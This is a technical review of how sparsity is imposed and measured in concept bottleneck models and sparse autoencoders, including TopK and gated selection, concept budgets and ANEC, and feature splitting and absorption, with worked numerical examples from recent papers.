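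The squared part can make an explanation longer when two concepts are duplicates, because splitting a weight of 0.4 equally between them leaves the L1 norm unchanged but halves the sum of squares, from 0.16 to 0.08. So it makes sense to remove duplicates first. When Uyterlinde and colleagues built their concept list for scenes, they dropped concepts whose names had a similarity above 0.9 to another concept's name.

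A sparse label layer doesn't mean that few concepts affect each prediction. Schrodi and colleagues counted a concept as active for an image if its score was not zero and it had a non-zero weight for at least one class. They compared their own model with two earlier ones, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, on ImageNet:

| Model | Limit | Average active concepts per image |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Penalty on the label weights | 4,238 |
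| VLG-CBM | About five label weights per class | 3,019 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, no selection | Penalty on the label weights | 3,000 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, with selection | The same penalty, and a limit per image | 42 |

A model with five weights per class and 1,000 classes has 5,000 weights, which can involve thousands of different concepts. Similarity scores also rarely reach zero. When Schrodi and colleagues removed a saw blade from a photograph, the saw-blade concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

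Whether 3,019 is the right number depends on the reader's question. Someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over the runner-up may need only ten weights. But any of the other concepts could change the decision by raising the score of a third class.

### Selecting concepts for each input

Schrodi and colleagues got from 3,000 concepts to 42 by putting a selection step between the concept scores and the label layer. They tried three functions for this step, each with a learned offset for every concept. The table shows each function's output for scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.12 if every offset is 0.2.

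| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Subtract the offset and set negative values to zero | 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Keep the score if it is above the offset, otherwise set it to zero | 0.5, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | Subtract the offset and keep only the k largest values | 0.3, 0, 0 |

ReLU and JumpReLU need a further penalty during training, because otherwise nothing would push the scores below their offsets. For JumpReLU this penalty is the L0 itself, so training has to use an approximate gradient. TopK fixes the number of concepts directly and worked best. Models with selection were mostly more accurate than earlier bottlenecks, but the comparison also reflects a different source of concepts. Schrodi and colleagues found theirs by decomposing the network's activations. At first their models relied too heavily on a single concept. Randomly switching off some of the selected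 concepts during training made the models base their decisions on more of them.

TopK selects the same number of concepts for a plain photograph as for a crowded one, while learned gates can vary the number. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) computed one gate per concept by multiplying the image's CLIP vector by a learned matrix and mapping each result to a value between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies its concept's contribution to every class. They compared three ways to keep most gates closed.

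The L1 version penalises the sum of the gate values. These values shrink but never quite reach zero, so the designer has to choose a threshold.

The L0 version multiplies each gate value by 1.2, subtracts 0.1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which is clipped to exactly 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04, which is clipped to exactly 1. During training, random noise in the gates gives each one a probability of being open. This probability changes smoothly, so training can penalise the expected number of open gates.

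The Bernoulli version opens each gate with probability π. It penalises the KL divergence between π and a sparse prior, under which any given gate is open for only one in 10,000 inputs. The penalty is 9.2 for a gate that is certain to be open, 3.9 for one that is open half the time, and 0.04 for one with a 1% chance of being open. A concept therefore has to reduce the label error substantially before its gate opens.

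After training the gates, Panousis and Marcos applied thresholds to them and retrained the label layer for each threshold. At equal sparsity, the three versions reached similar accuracy, and all did much better than cutting off low concept scores.

### Small activations and concentrated activations

Penalties on activations can also differ in what they count as sparse. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, added small concept layers to language models that classify texts by topic, emotion or toxicity. Nobody chose the concepts in advance, so the training loss had to make the features selective. It includes an L1 penalty, a penalty on open gates, and an exclusivity loss. To compute the exclusivity loss, they divide each absolute activation by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The loss is the entropy of these shares:

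−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is zero if one feature has the whole activation and largest if all features share it equally. Three inputs with four features each show how it differs from L1:

| Activations | L0 | L1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The first two rows have the same L1, although a person would find the first much easier to read. The exclusivity loss distinguishes them, but it doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, because dividing every activation by ten leaves the shares unchanged. A network can lower its L1 penalty by shrinking every activation, but it can lower the exclusivity loss only by moving activation from weaker features to stronger ones. The penalties therefore complement each other, but neither depends on what the text contains,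 so a comment that really expresses four emotions equally gets the highest exclusivity loss.

The exclusivity loss made little difference when Ranjbar and colleagues trained a model with 672 features to recognise 28 emotions and removed one penalty at a time. With all the penalties, the ten strongest features accounted for 13.0% of the total activation. This fell to 12.0% without the exclusivity loss and to 7.6% without the L1 penalty. But the exclusivity loss had a sixth of the weight of the L1 penalty, so the test doesn't show how well a stronger version would work.

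The same experiments help to show whether the concept model's lower score comes from the bottleneck or from sparsity. Ranjbar and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average across all emotions of a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. An ordinary network scored 0.523 and the concept model 0.459. A model with the same concept layers but none of the penalties scored 0.451, so the drop came from the bottleneck rather than from sparsity.

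### Scores that are sparse from the start

Some concept scores are zero for most inputs because of the way the model computes them. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one concept layer for images and another for texts. The model sets all negative scores to zero and scales each list of scores so that their squares add up to 1. To compare an image with a class name, it multiplies their two scores for each concept and adds up the largest products, usually five. No concept can count against a class, so a red throat in the image can't directly lower a species' score.

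The scaling makes L1 a better measure of sparsity, since the scores can no longer all shrink together. One active concept gives an L1 of 1, and n equally active concepts give √n. Shi and colleagues compared four ways to process the scores:

| Processing | L1 of image scores | L1 of text scores |
|---|---|---|
| Negative scores set to zero | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Squaring | 58.8 | 23.5 |
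| None | 63.0 | 60.7 |

For images, setting negative scores to zero gave an L1 of 2.7, compared with 11.7 for the sigmoid, the next best option. These values correspond to about 7 and 137 equally active concepts, respectively. Shi and colleagues say that the extra sparsity doesn't lower accuracy, but their comparison of the four options doesn't report accuracy.

Uyterlinde and colleagues get zeros from geometry. They use an existing network that places images and texts in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits a hierarchy, because general concepts such as "animal" can lie near the centre and the many specific ones further out. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and the images it describes should lie inside. The cone's half-angle is

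ω = arcsin(2K / (√c × r)),

where r measures how far out the concept lies, and K = 0.04 and c = 0.1 are constants. A concept at r = 0.27 has a half-angle of about 70 degrees, and one at r = 0.5 has about 30 degrees, so specific concepts have narrower cones. Uyterlinde and colleagues remove concepts with r below 0.27, since their cones would include almost everything.

The concept's score is max(0, η − φ/ω), where φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.2, an image 45 degrees from the axis scores 0.56 for the wide cone and 0 for the narrow one. The method produces these zeros without training, but its accuracy depends on the network. On SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, it reached 69.9% accuracy with 50 concepts. With an older hyperbolic network, whose training didn't explicitly arrange concepts from general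 to specific, it reached 51.1%.

### Pruning the concept set

Gates and sparse scores shorten each explanation but leave a long list of concepts that someone has to name and check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, build a short list by starting with no concepts and adding one at a time. For images, they choose from 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same image network serves as the "teacher". Each round has four steps:

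1. Fit the teacher's outputs with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and record the part that remains unexplained (the residual).
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck.
3. Make a shortlist of the features that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the feature on the shortlist that best matches the residual, and retrain the label layer.

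For a single output, the match in step 4 is |Σcᵢrᵢ| / √Σcᵢ², where cᵢ is the feature's activation on image i and rᵢ is the residual. Suppose the residuals on four images are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A feature with activation 1 on the first two images and 0 on the others scores 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. A feature active only on the first image scores 1, and one equally active on all four scores 0. Round 11 on a set of ten everyday object classes added a feature for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws.

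The rounds end when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher, when it stops improving, or when no useful candidates remain. The final sets varied a lot in size:

| Task | Concepts | Accuracy compared with the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday object classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 |
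| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of classes is a poor guide to the number of concepts needed. The task with the fewest classes needed the most concepts, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the skin images and to a weak teacher. Choosing features at random instead of selecting them carefully increased the average set from 145 concepts to 231 and widened the gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points. Using only yes-or-no activations raised the number of concepts needed for everyday objects from 34 to 90, so the strength of an activation carries useful information.

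A final training stage lets the number of concepts vary between images. Each training step keeps only the first l concepts in order of discovery, with l drawn at random, so the label layer learns to work with any number. For a new image, the model can add concepts one by one until its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

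The selection favours concepts that help match the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher uses the surrounding water to classify boats, the bottleneck will probably include a concept for water. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person is more likely to notice this in a list of a few dozen concepts than in a list of thousands.

### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare bottlenecks, since even random concepts predict well if there are enough of them. Shi and colleagues explain why. Suppose an image network produces 512 numbers, and a good ordinary classifier multiplies them by a matrix W. A bottleneck with 512 random concepts first multiplies the numbers by a random matrix R. A label layer with weights WR⁻¹ then undoes this multiplication and makes exactly the same predictions as the original classifier.

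Undoing the mixing generally takes nearly all the weights, so limiting how many can be used prevents it. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero label weights per class. Accuracy at a given NEC is called ANEC, so ANEC-5 is a model's accuracy with an average of five non-zero weights per class. Comparing models at the same NEC keeps any of them from gaining accuracy just by using more concepts. Shi and colleagues tested five methods on ImageNet with the same image network and found ANEC-5 scores from 3.8% to 70.5%. Their own model scored highest, ahead of VLG-CBM at 59.7%, although VLG-CBM was slightly better on birds.

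Uyterlinde and colleagues measured accuracy at limits ranging from 5 to 100 concepts per prediction. The table compares their hyperbolic model with a label-free bottleneck that uses ordinary similarity scores, which are dense. Both models use image networks trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Data and model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
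|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, hyperbolic | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-100, dense scores | 39.7 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| SUN397, hyperbolic | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| SUN397, dense scores | 45.8 | 53.4 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet, hyperbolic | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet, dense scores | 7.7 | 15.3 | 30.7 | 47.3 | 53.7 |
| Birds, hyperbolic | 13.5 | 20.8 | 25.8 | 36.8 | 43.6 |
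| Birds, dense scores | 6.4 | 11.0 | 17.7 | 30.8 | 40.7 |

Reducing the number of concepts from 100 to 5 lowers the hyperbolic model's score by 27.5 points on CIFAR-100, 22.0 on SUN397, 38.9 on ImageNet and 30.1 on the bird dataset. Most of the loss comes from the later cuts, when few concepts remain. On SUN397, the score drops only 1.4 points from 100 concepts to 50, but 9.0 points from 10 to 5.

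The hyperbolic model might do better simply because its scores are sparse. To test this, Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only the dense model's highest scores, to match the hyperbolic model's number of active concepts. With 5 concepts, the dense model's accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.8% to 42.3% on SUN397. The researchers conclude that sparsity alone doesn't explain their results. This is convincing when few concepts are kept, but with 50, the reduced model was as accurate as the full dense model on both datasets.

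ANEC figures from different papers are hard to compare. The label-free method reached 52.9% on ImageNet with five concepts in Shi and colleagues' tests, but only 7.7% in the table above. The two tests used different image networks and may also have counted concepts differently. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the budget as a strict limit on active concepts, whereas NEC is an average over classes. Rankings can also change with the budget. On SUN397, a label-free bottleneck whose image network was trained on 20 times more data scored lower than the model it was compared with when both used five concepts (40.0% against 45.8%), but higher without a limit (79.0% against 70.5%).

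A strict limit on the number of concepts can also make explanations inconsistent. If "school" is active for a photograph, "building" should be active too. Uyterlinde and colleagues checked 1,503 such pairs for SUN397. At their loosest setting, when the specific concept was active, the general one was also active 84% of the time. At the strictest setting, this fell to 17% for the hyperbolic model and 8% for the dense one. Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders has a similar effect.

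### Sparse predictions from the wrong concepts

ANEC counts concepts whether or not they appear in the picture. Panousis and Marcos tested whether concepts were present, using bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes. They trained some models on these labels to predict the attributes, and gave others only CLIP's similarity scores. For each photograph, they measured the explanation's precision, the share of active attributes that were labeled as present.

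| Model | Active attributes | Precision (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scores, Bernoulli gates | 11 | 54 | 77.5 |
| Trained scores, 8 highest | 8 | 75 | 34.1 |
| Trained scores, 32 highest | 31 | 55 | 60.7 |
| CLIP scores, L0 gates | 51 | 15 | 83.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 12 | 17 | 70.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 52 | 11 | 55.5 |

The most accurate model was wrong about 85% of the attributes it used. Listing nearly all 312 attributes gives a precision of about 11%, as would choosing attributes at random. Post-hoc CBM, another bottleneck with a penalty on its label weights, did about as well. Changing the strength of that penalty altered the number of concepts and the accuracy, but precision stayed at 10 to 11%. Panousis and Marcos note that Post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM were designed for much larger concept sets, which may put them at a disadvantage here. Annotators can also disagree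 about whether an attribute is present.

Panousis and Marcos use "flexibility" to mean a model's freedom to improve its accuracy by using concepts that don't match the picture. CLIP's accuracy on these bird attributes is close to chance, but its scores still differ between species in ways that a label layer can use. A score named "red bill" can therefore help identify a species with a black bill.

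Learned gates add to this flexibility. The 8 attributes with the highest trained scores were right three quarters of the time, but using them gave a species accuracy of only 34.1%. The Bernoulli gates opened for about 11 attributes, and species accuracy was 77.5% even though only about half of those attributes were present. The gates are computed from the whole image vector and trained only on species labels, so which gates are open can give the label layer information about the species, whatever the attributes are called.

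To expose such models, Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity S (the share of inactive concepts), precision P and accuracy A into one number, their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A low value for any of the three pulls the result down. The model with Bernoulli gates has a Clarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the most accurate model. The measure is less useful for choosing between small budgets, because with 312 concepts, going from 10 active to 30 only lowers S from 0.97 to 0.90. Panousis and Marcos found that leaving S out didn't change the models' ranking.

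### Choosing a budget

These results suggest the following procedure for choosing a budget.

1. Decide what to count. Active concepts per input matter most to someone reading one explanation, weights per class to someone comparing classes, and the size of the set to whoever has to name the concepts.
2. Train a classifier without a bottleneck and a bottleneck without a limit, both on the same underlying network. The first shows what the bottleneck costs, and the second shows what sparsity adds to that cost.
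3. Try budgets such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and retrain the label layer for each one.
4. Measure accuracy for each class as well as overall. In Ranjbar and colleagues' emotion model, F1 fell by 0.12 for the rarest emotions and by 0.03 for the most common ones.
5. Label the concepts in a sample of inputs and measure precision at each budget.
6. Look for the point where extra concepts stop helping much. For the hyperbolic model on SUN397, each added concept brings 1.8 points between 5 and 10, 0.7 between 10 and 20, and 0.1 between 20 and 50. A budget of 20 is a reasonable choice there, if the explanations are still short enough for their readers.
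7. Repeat the test with random concepts. If accuracy hardly changes, the limit is too loose for the concepts' names to matter.
8. Confirm the choice on data that played no part in it. When Stammer and colleagues loosened their stopping rule for skin lesions, the gap to the teacher grew by 5.7 points on the data used for selection but by only 0.4 on the test data.

A budget is probably too tight if a few more concepts would raise accuracy sharply, if some inputs have no active concepts, or if specific concepts are often active without the general ones that include them. It can be too tight even when the active concepts are usually correct. When Panousis and Marcos kept only bird attributes with a score of at least 0.9, two or three remained per photograph. Those attributes were correct 88% of the time, but accuracy was 15%.

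If removing many concepts doesn't affect accuracy, the budget is too loose. In the same bird model, raising the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.05 removed about 200 of the 298 active attributes. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, and precision rose from 11% to 28%. Accuracy can also improve with fewer concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues' bird model was most accurate with about 150 active concepts and became less accurate beyond that.

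Sometimes accuracy stays too low whatever the limit on concepts. At its best, that bird model classified 45.3% of the photographs correctly, while a linear classifier on the same image network reached 58.7%. In such a case the designer needs better concepts or better concept scores, because changing the limit can't add information missing from the scores.

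## Extracting sparse features from a trained network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that an ordinary network has learned, without needing concept labels. SAEs have found many interpretable features in large language models. However, each SAE design suits concepts of a particular shape, and training an SAE to use few dictionary entries can split concepts, mix them or leave gaps in them.

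### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into m activations, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild x:

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ

Entry i has encoder weights wᵢ, an offset cᵢ and a direction dᵢ. The vector b is fixed. The function σ sets most activations to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and limits how many entries are active. The network under study stays unchanged.

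One way to limit them is an L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues used a ReLU for σ and minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁‖d₁‖ + … + aₘ‖dₘ‖).

If the penalty didn't include the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Other SAEs use TopK or JumpReLU, which work much as they do in bottlenecks that select concepts for each input. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others.

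Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries: "bed" with direction (1, 0), "lamp" with (0, 1) and "window" with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights equal the directions. A room with only a window, at strength 2, has the activation vector (1.2, 1.6). The weighted sum is 2.0 for window, but it is also 1.2 for bed and 1.6 for lamp, because the window direction overlaps with theirs.

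| Rule | Bed | Lamp | Window | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 |
| ReLU, offset −1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | (0.18, 0.24) | 2.89 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

With a ReLU, an offset large enough to reduce the bed's and lamp's activations to zero also removes most of the window's activation. Larger encoder weights can correct this for only one window strength. If the window's weights are five times larger and its offset is −8, a window of strength 2 gets the correct activation of 2, but one of strength 1.8 gets an activation of 1. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this problem because they decide whether an entry is active without changing its value. However, this JumpReLU would miss a window of strength 1.5, and TopK activates an entry even when the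 room contains none of the three objects, as long as any weighted sum is positive.

### Why sparsity can pull concepts apart

The vector (1.2, 1.6) has at least two exact explanations: a window of strength 2, or a bed of strength 1.2 with a lamp of strength 1.6. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the window has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 2.0, while the bed and lamp together have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.8. A sparsity limit therefore favors the window. If most inputs contain only a few concepts, the sparsest explanation will often be the true one.

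This can fail when directions overlap heavily. A room with a bed and a lamp, each at strength 2, has the vector (2, 2). A window of strength 2.5 with a bed of strength 0.5 gives the same vector, but its L1 norm is 3 instead of 4, so the penalty favours the wrong explanation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Donoho and Elad's theorem that an exact explanation is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active entries, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In the example, μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.1, so the guarantee covers only single objects. With μ = 0.05, it covers up to ten active entries. Large layers have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which is the main reason to expect SAEs to work there. But the theorem assumes that the dictionary is already correct, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary. An SAE's encoder also computes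 the activations in a single step, without searching for the sparsest explanation.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

By 2023, researchers had used SAEs to find readable features in small language models, but it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the middle layer's activations.

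One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and descriptions in several other languages, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this entry at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

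Another feature responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These experiments show that the model uses the features, though they don't show that each feature affects only one concept.

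The entries were also not just copies of neurons. In a random sample, 82% of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Randomly chosen entries were on average easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure whether an entry activates every time its concept is present. An entry can activate only when its concept is present and still miss many instances of that concept.

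### Choosing the dictionary size

A dictionary needs to be large to cover rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own entry depended mostly on how often its name occurred in the training text. The chance of having an entry passed 50% when the name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries.

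A dictionary entry is dead if it doesn't respond to anything after training. About 2% of entries were dead in the dictionary with 1 million entries, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left about 12 million live entries in the larger dictionary. Several entries can together identify a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, an entry for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" together identify New York City. But nobody can then find or change the concept through a single entry.

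Larger dictionaries also split one concept across several entries, which is known as feature splitting. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate entries for words starting with a capital "L" and words starting with a small "l". They detect splits by training a classifier on the best entry for a concept and then on the best two. If the second entry improves the classifier a lot, the concept is probably split between them.

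Splitting is often harmless. Someone who wants to know whether a word starts with "L" can combine the two entries, and someone interested in capital letters needs them separate. Splitting becomes a problem when there are too many pieces to find, or when someone switches off one piece and assumes the whole concept is gone.

### Each design assumes a shape

The choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK also affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of the feature space in which an entry is active under each of the three. An entry represents a concept cleanly only if this region matches the one the concept occupies.

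| Design | Region in which an entry is active | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Concepts that no flat boundary separates from the others |
| TopK | Pyramids that open outwards from the origin | Concepts that differ only in strength, or that need more than k entries |
| SpaDE | The area around a learned point | Concepts that distance doesn't separate |

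For example, suppose one concept forms a cluster near the origin and others form clusters further out on all sides. Any flat boundary with the inner cluster on one side also has some outer clusters on that side. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional data with clusters at different distances from the origin. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the best entry for an outer cluster had an F1 of 1, and the best entry for an inner cluster had an F1 of at most 0.5.

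TopK worked poorly when concepts had different numbers of dimensions. In another test, five artificial concepts had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. A k large enough for the largest concept makes the SAE use far too many entries for the smallest. ReLU and JumpReLU could use different numbers of entries for different concepts.

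Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from the input to a learned point for each entry, much like the prototype networks described earlier, and turns these distances into activations that add up to 1. If the squared distances are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and the scaling factor is 1, the activations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second squared distance grows to 1.6, the activations become 1, 0 and 0. The number of active entries can therefore change with the input.

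SpaDE separated both the inner and the outer clusters perfectly. On activations of the vision network DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, its best entries also matched the classes better than the best entries of the other designs. These tests favour a method based on distance, because every input belonged to exactly one concept. Photographs of rooms with both beds and lamps would be a harder test. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

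### Concepts that fill a surface

An ordinary SAE has to cover a loop such as the days of the week with separate entries, and nothing in its training marks those entries as parts of one concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the entries into blocks. Its block-sparse featurizers limit how many blocks are active but allow any number of non-zero values inside an active block. The active blocks show which concepts are present, and the values inside each block show where on that concept's surface the input lies.

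Fel and colleagues tried three versions. The first keeps the k blocks with the largest length, where a block with values (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The second does the same but makes the directions inside each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The third subtracts a fixed amount from each block's length and sets any block shorter than that amount to zero. Subtracting 1 turns (3, 4) into (2.4, 3.2) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0).

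All three versions allow negative values, because a ReLU would cut off part of a loop around the origin. Which blocks are active depends only on each block's length as a vector, so rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change the selection. A single entry in a block therefore has no meaning of its own, and a person has to interpret the block as a whole.

In one test, Fel and colleagues added up points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and rings, and checked how well each method recovered each shape's contribution to the sum. The best-matching blocks explained 93 to 97% of a shape's variance, while the best entries of a TopK SAE explained about 53%. The data exactly matched the assumptions behind blocks, so the test mainly shows how an SAE fails when it treats a surface as a line.

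Results from real networks are less direct because nobody knows the true concepts. On the vision network DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and typical concepts had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that several curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, all read from one continuous surface of curves. Examining the neurons one by one would have made this single concept look like several.

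A builder still has to choose the block size. Larger blocks almost always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by total description length instead.

### Absorption is cheaper than the truth

Feature absorption, which can leave a "bird" entry inactive for sparrows, also affects spelling features. The word "short" starts with "S", so a correct dictionary would activate both a "short" entry and a "starts with S" entry. The SAE can activate one fewer entry by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry. The reconstruction remains perfect, but the "starts with S" entry no longer activates for "short".

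Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features on perpendicular directions. The SAE learned all four correctly when they were independent. But when a specific feature, active on 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside a general one, active on 25%, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE entry seemed to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it stayed inactive for "short". A different entry, which a person would have labelled "short", responded to that word in its various spellings. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main entry's did, but it was about five times more active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the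 "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had almost no effect, so the model had been getting the first letter from that component.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds that others had published. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity helped only partly. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, a "starts with S" entry may work for 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A person who checks only the inputs that activate the entry will never see the words it misses. If the entry were meant to detect deception or bias, the missed cases could matter most.

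### Making absorption expensive

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that the cause is a sparsity limit that considers each input separately. They add a penalty that looks at a whole batch. For each entry i, it finds the entry j with the most similar direction and adds

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖).

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of entry i's squared activations over the batch.

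Suppose 25 words in a batch of 100 start with "S", and five of those 25 are "short". Each concept has strength 1 when present, and the true directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular. If the entry for "short" absorbs the "starts with S" concept, its direction points halfway between the two true directions, and its activation on "short" is √2.

| Measure over the batch | Separate entries | After absorption |
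|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | 30 | 25 |
| L1 | 30 | 27.1 |
| ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖ | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| C2R penalty for each entry | 0 | 3.8 |

L0 and L1 favour absorption, while C2R favours separate entries. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of the two lengths discourages splitting and absorption under a condition on how strong and frequent the general concept is. The condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked.

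In SAEs with 65,536 dictionary entries trained on Gemma 2 2B, adding C2R to BatchTopK reduced feature splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. C2R also did better than OrtSAE, which simply pushes similar directions apart. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, had even less splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

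C2R left individual entries about as readable as before, and it didn't noticeably improve results on a test of whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged. It mainly changes how the SAE divides concepts between entries. A stronger version could cause new problems, because two different concepts may have similar directions for good reasons. Without the restriction to similar directions, the penalty damaged the reconstruction.

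### Checking the L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in tests with artificial data that even concepts that don't imply each other can end up in one entry if the L0 is too low. They also proved that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

In a real network, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several L0 values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in each dictionary. If many entries contain a piece of the same concept, their directions become more alike and the average rises. With artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

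For SAEs with 32,768 entries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that could use only a few entries also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs for large models have an L0 below 100. For one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat above 200, so the method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one.

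There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some entries seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more concepts. A trained BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all entries, whereas JumpReLU can learn a separate one for each, which may explain why it performed better at high L0. Much lower values worked best in Chanin and colleagues' spelling tests on the same model, between 25 and 100 depending on the layer, and the results varied between letters. It makes sense to choose the L0 by testing on the kind of concept that matters for the application. C2R's main tests used values from 60 to 120, so they don't show how much C2R would help near 200.

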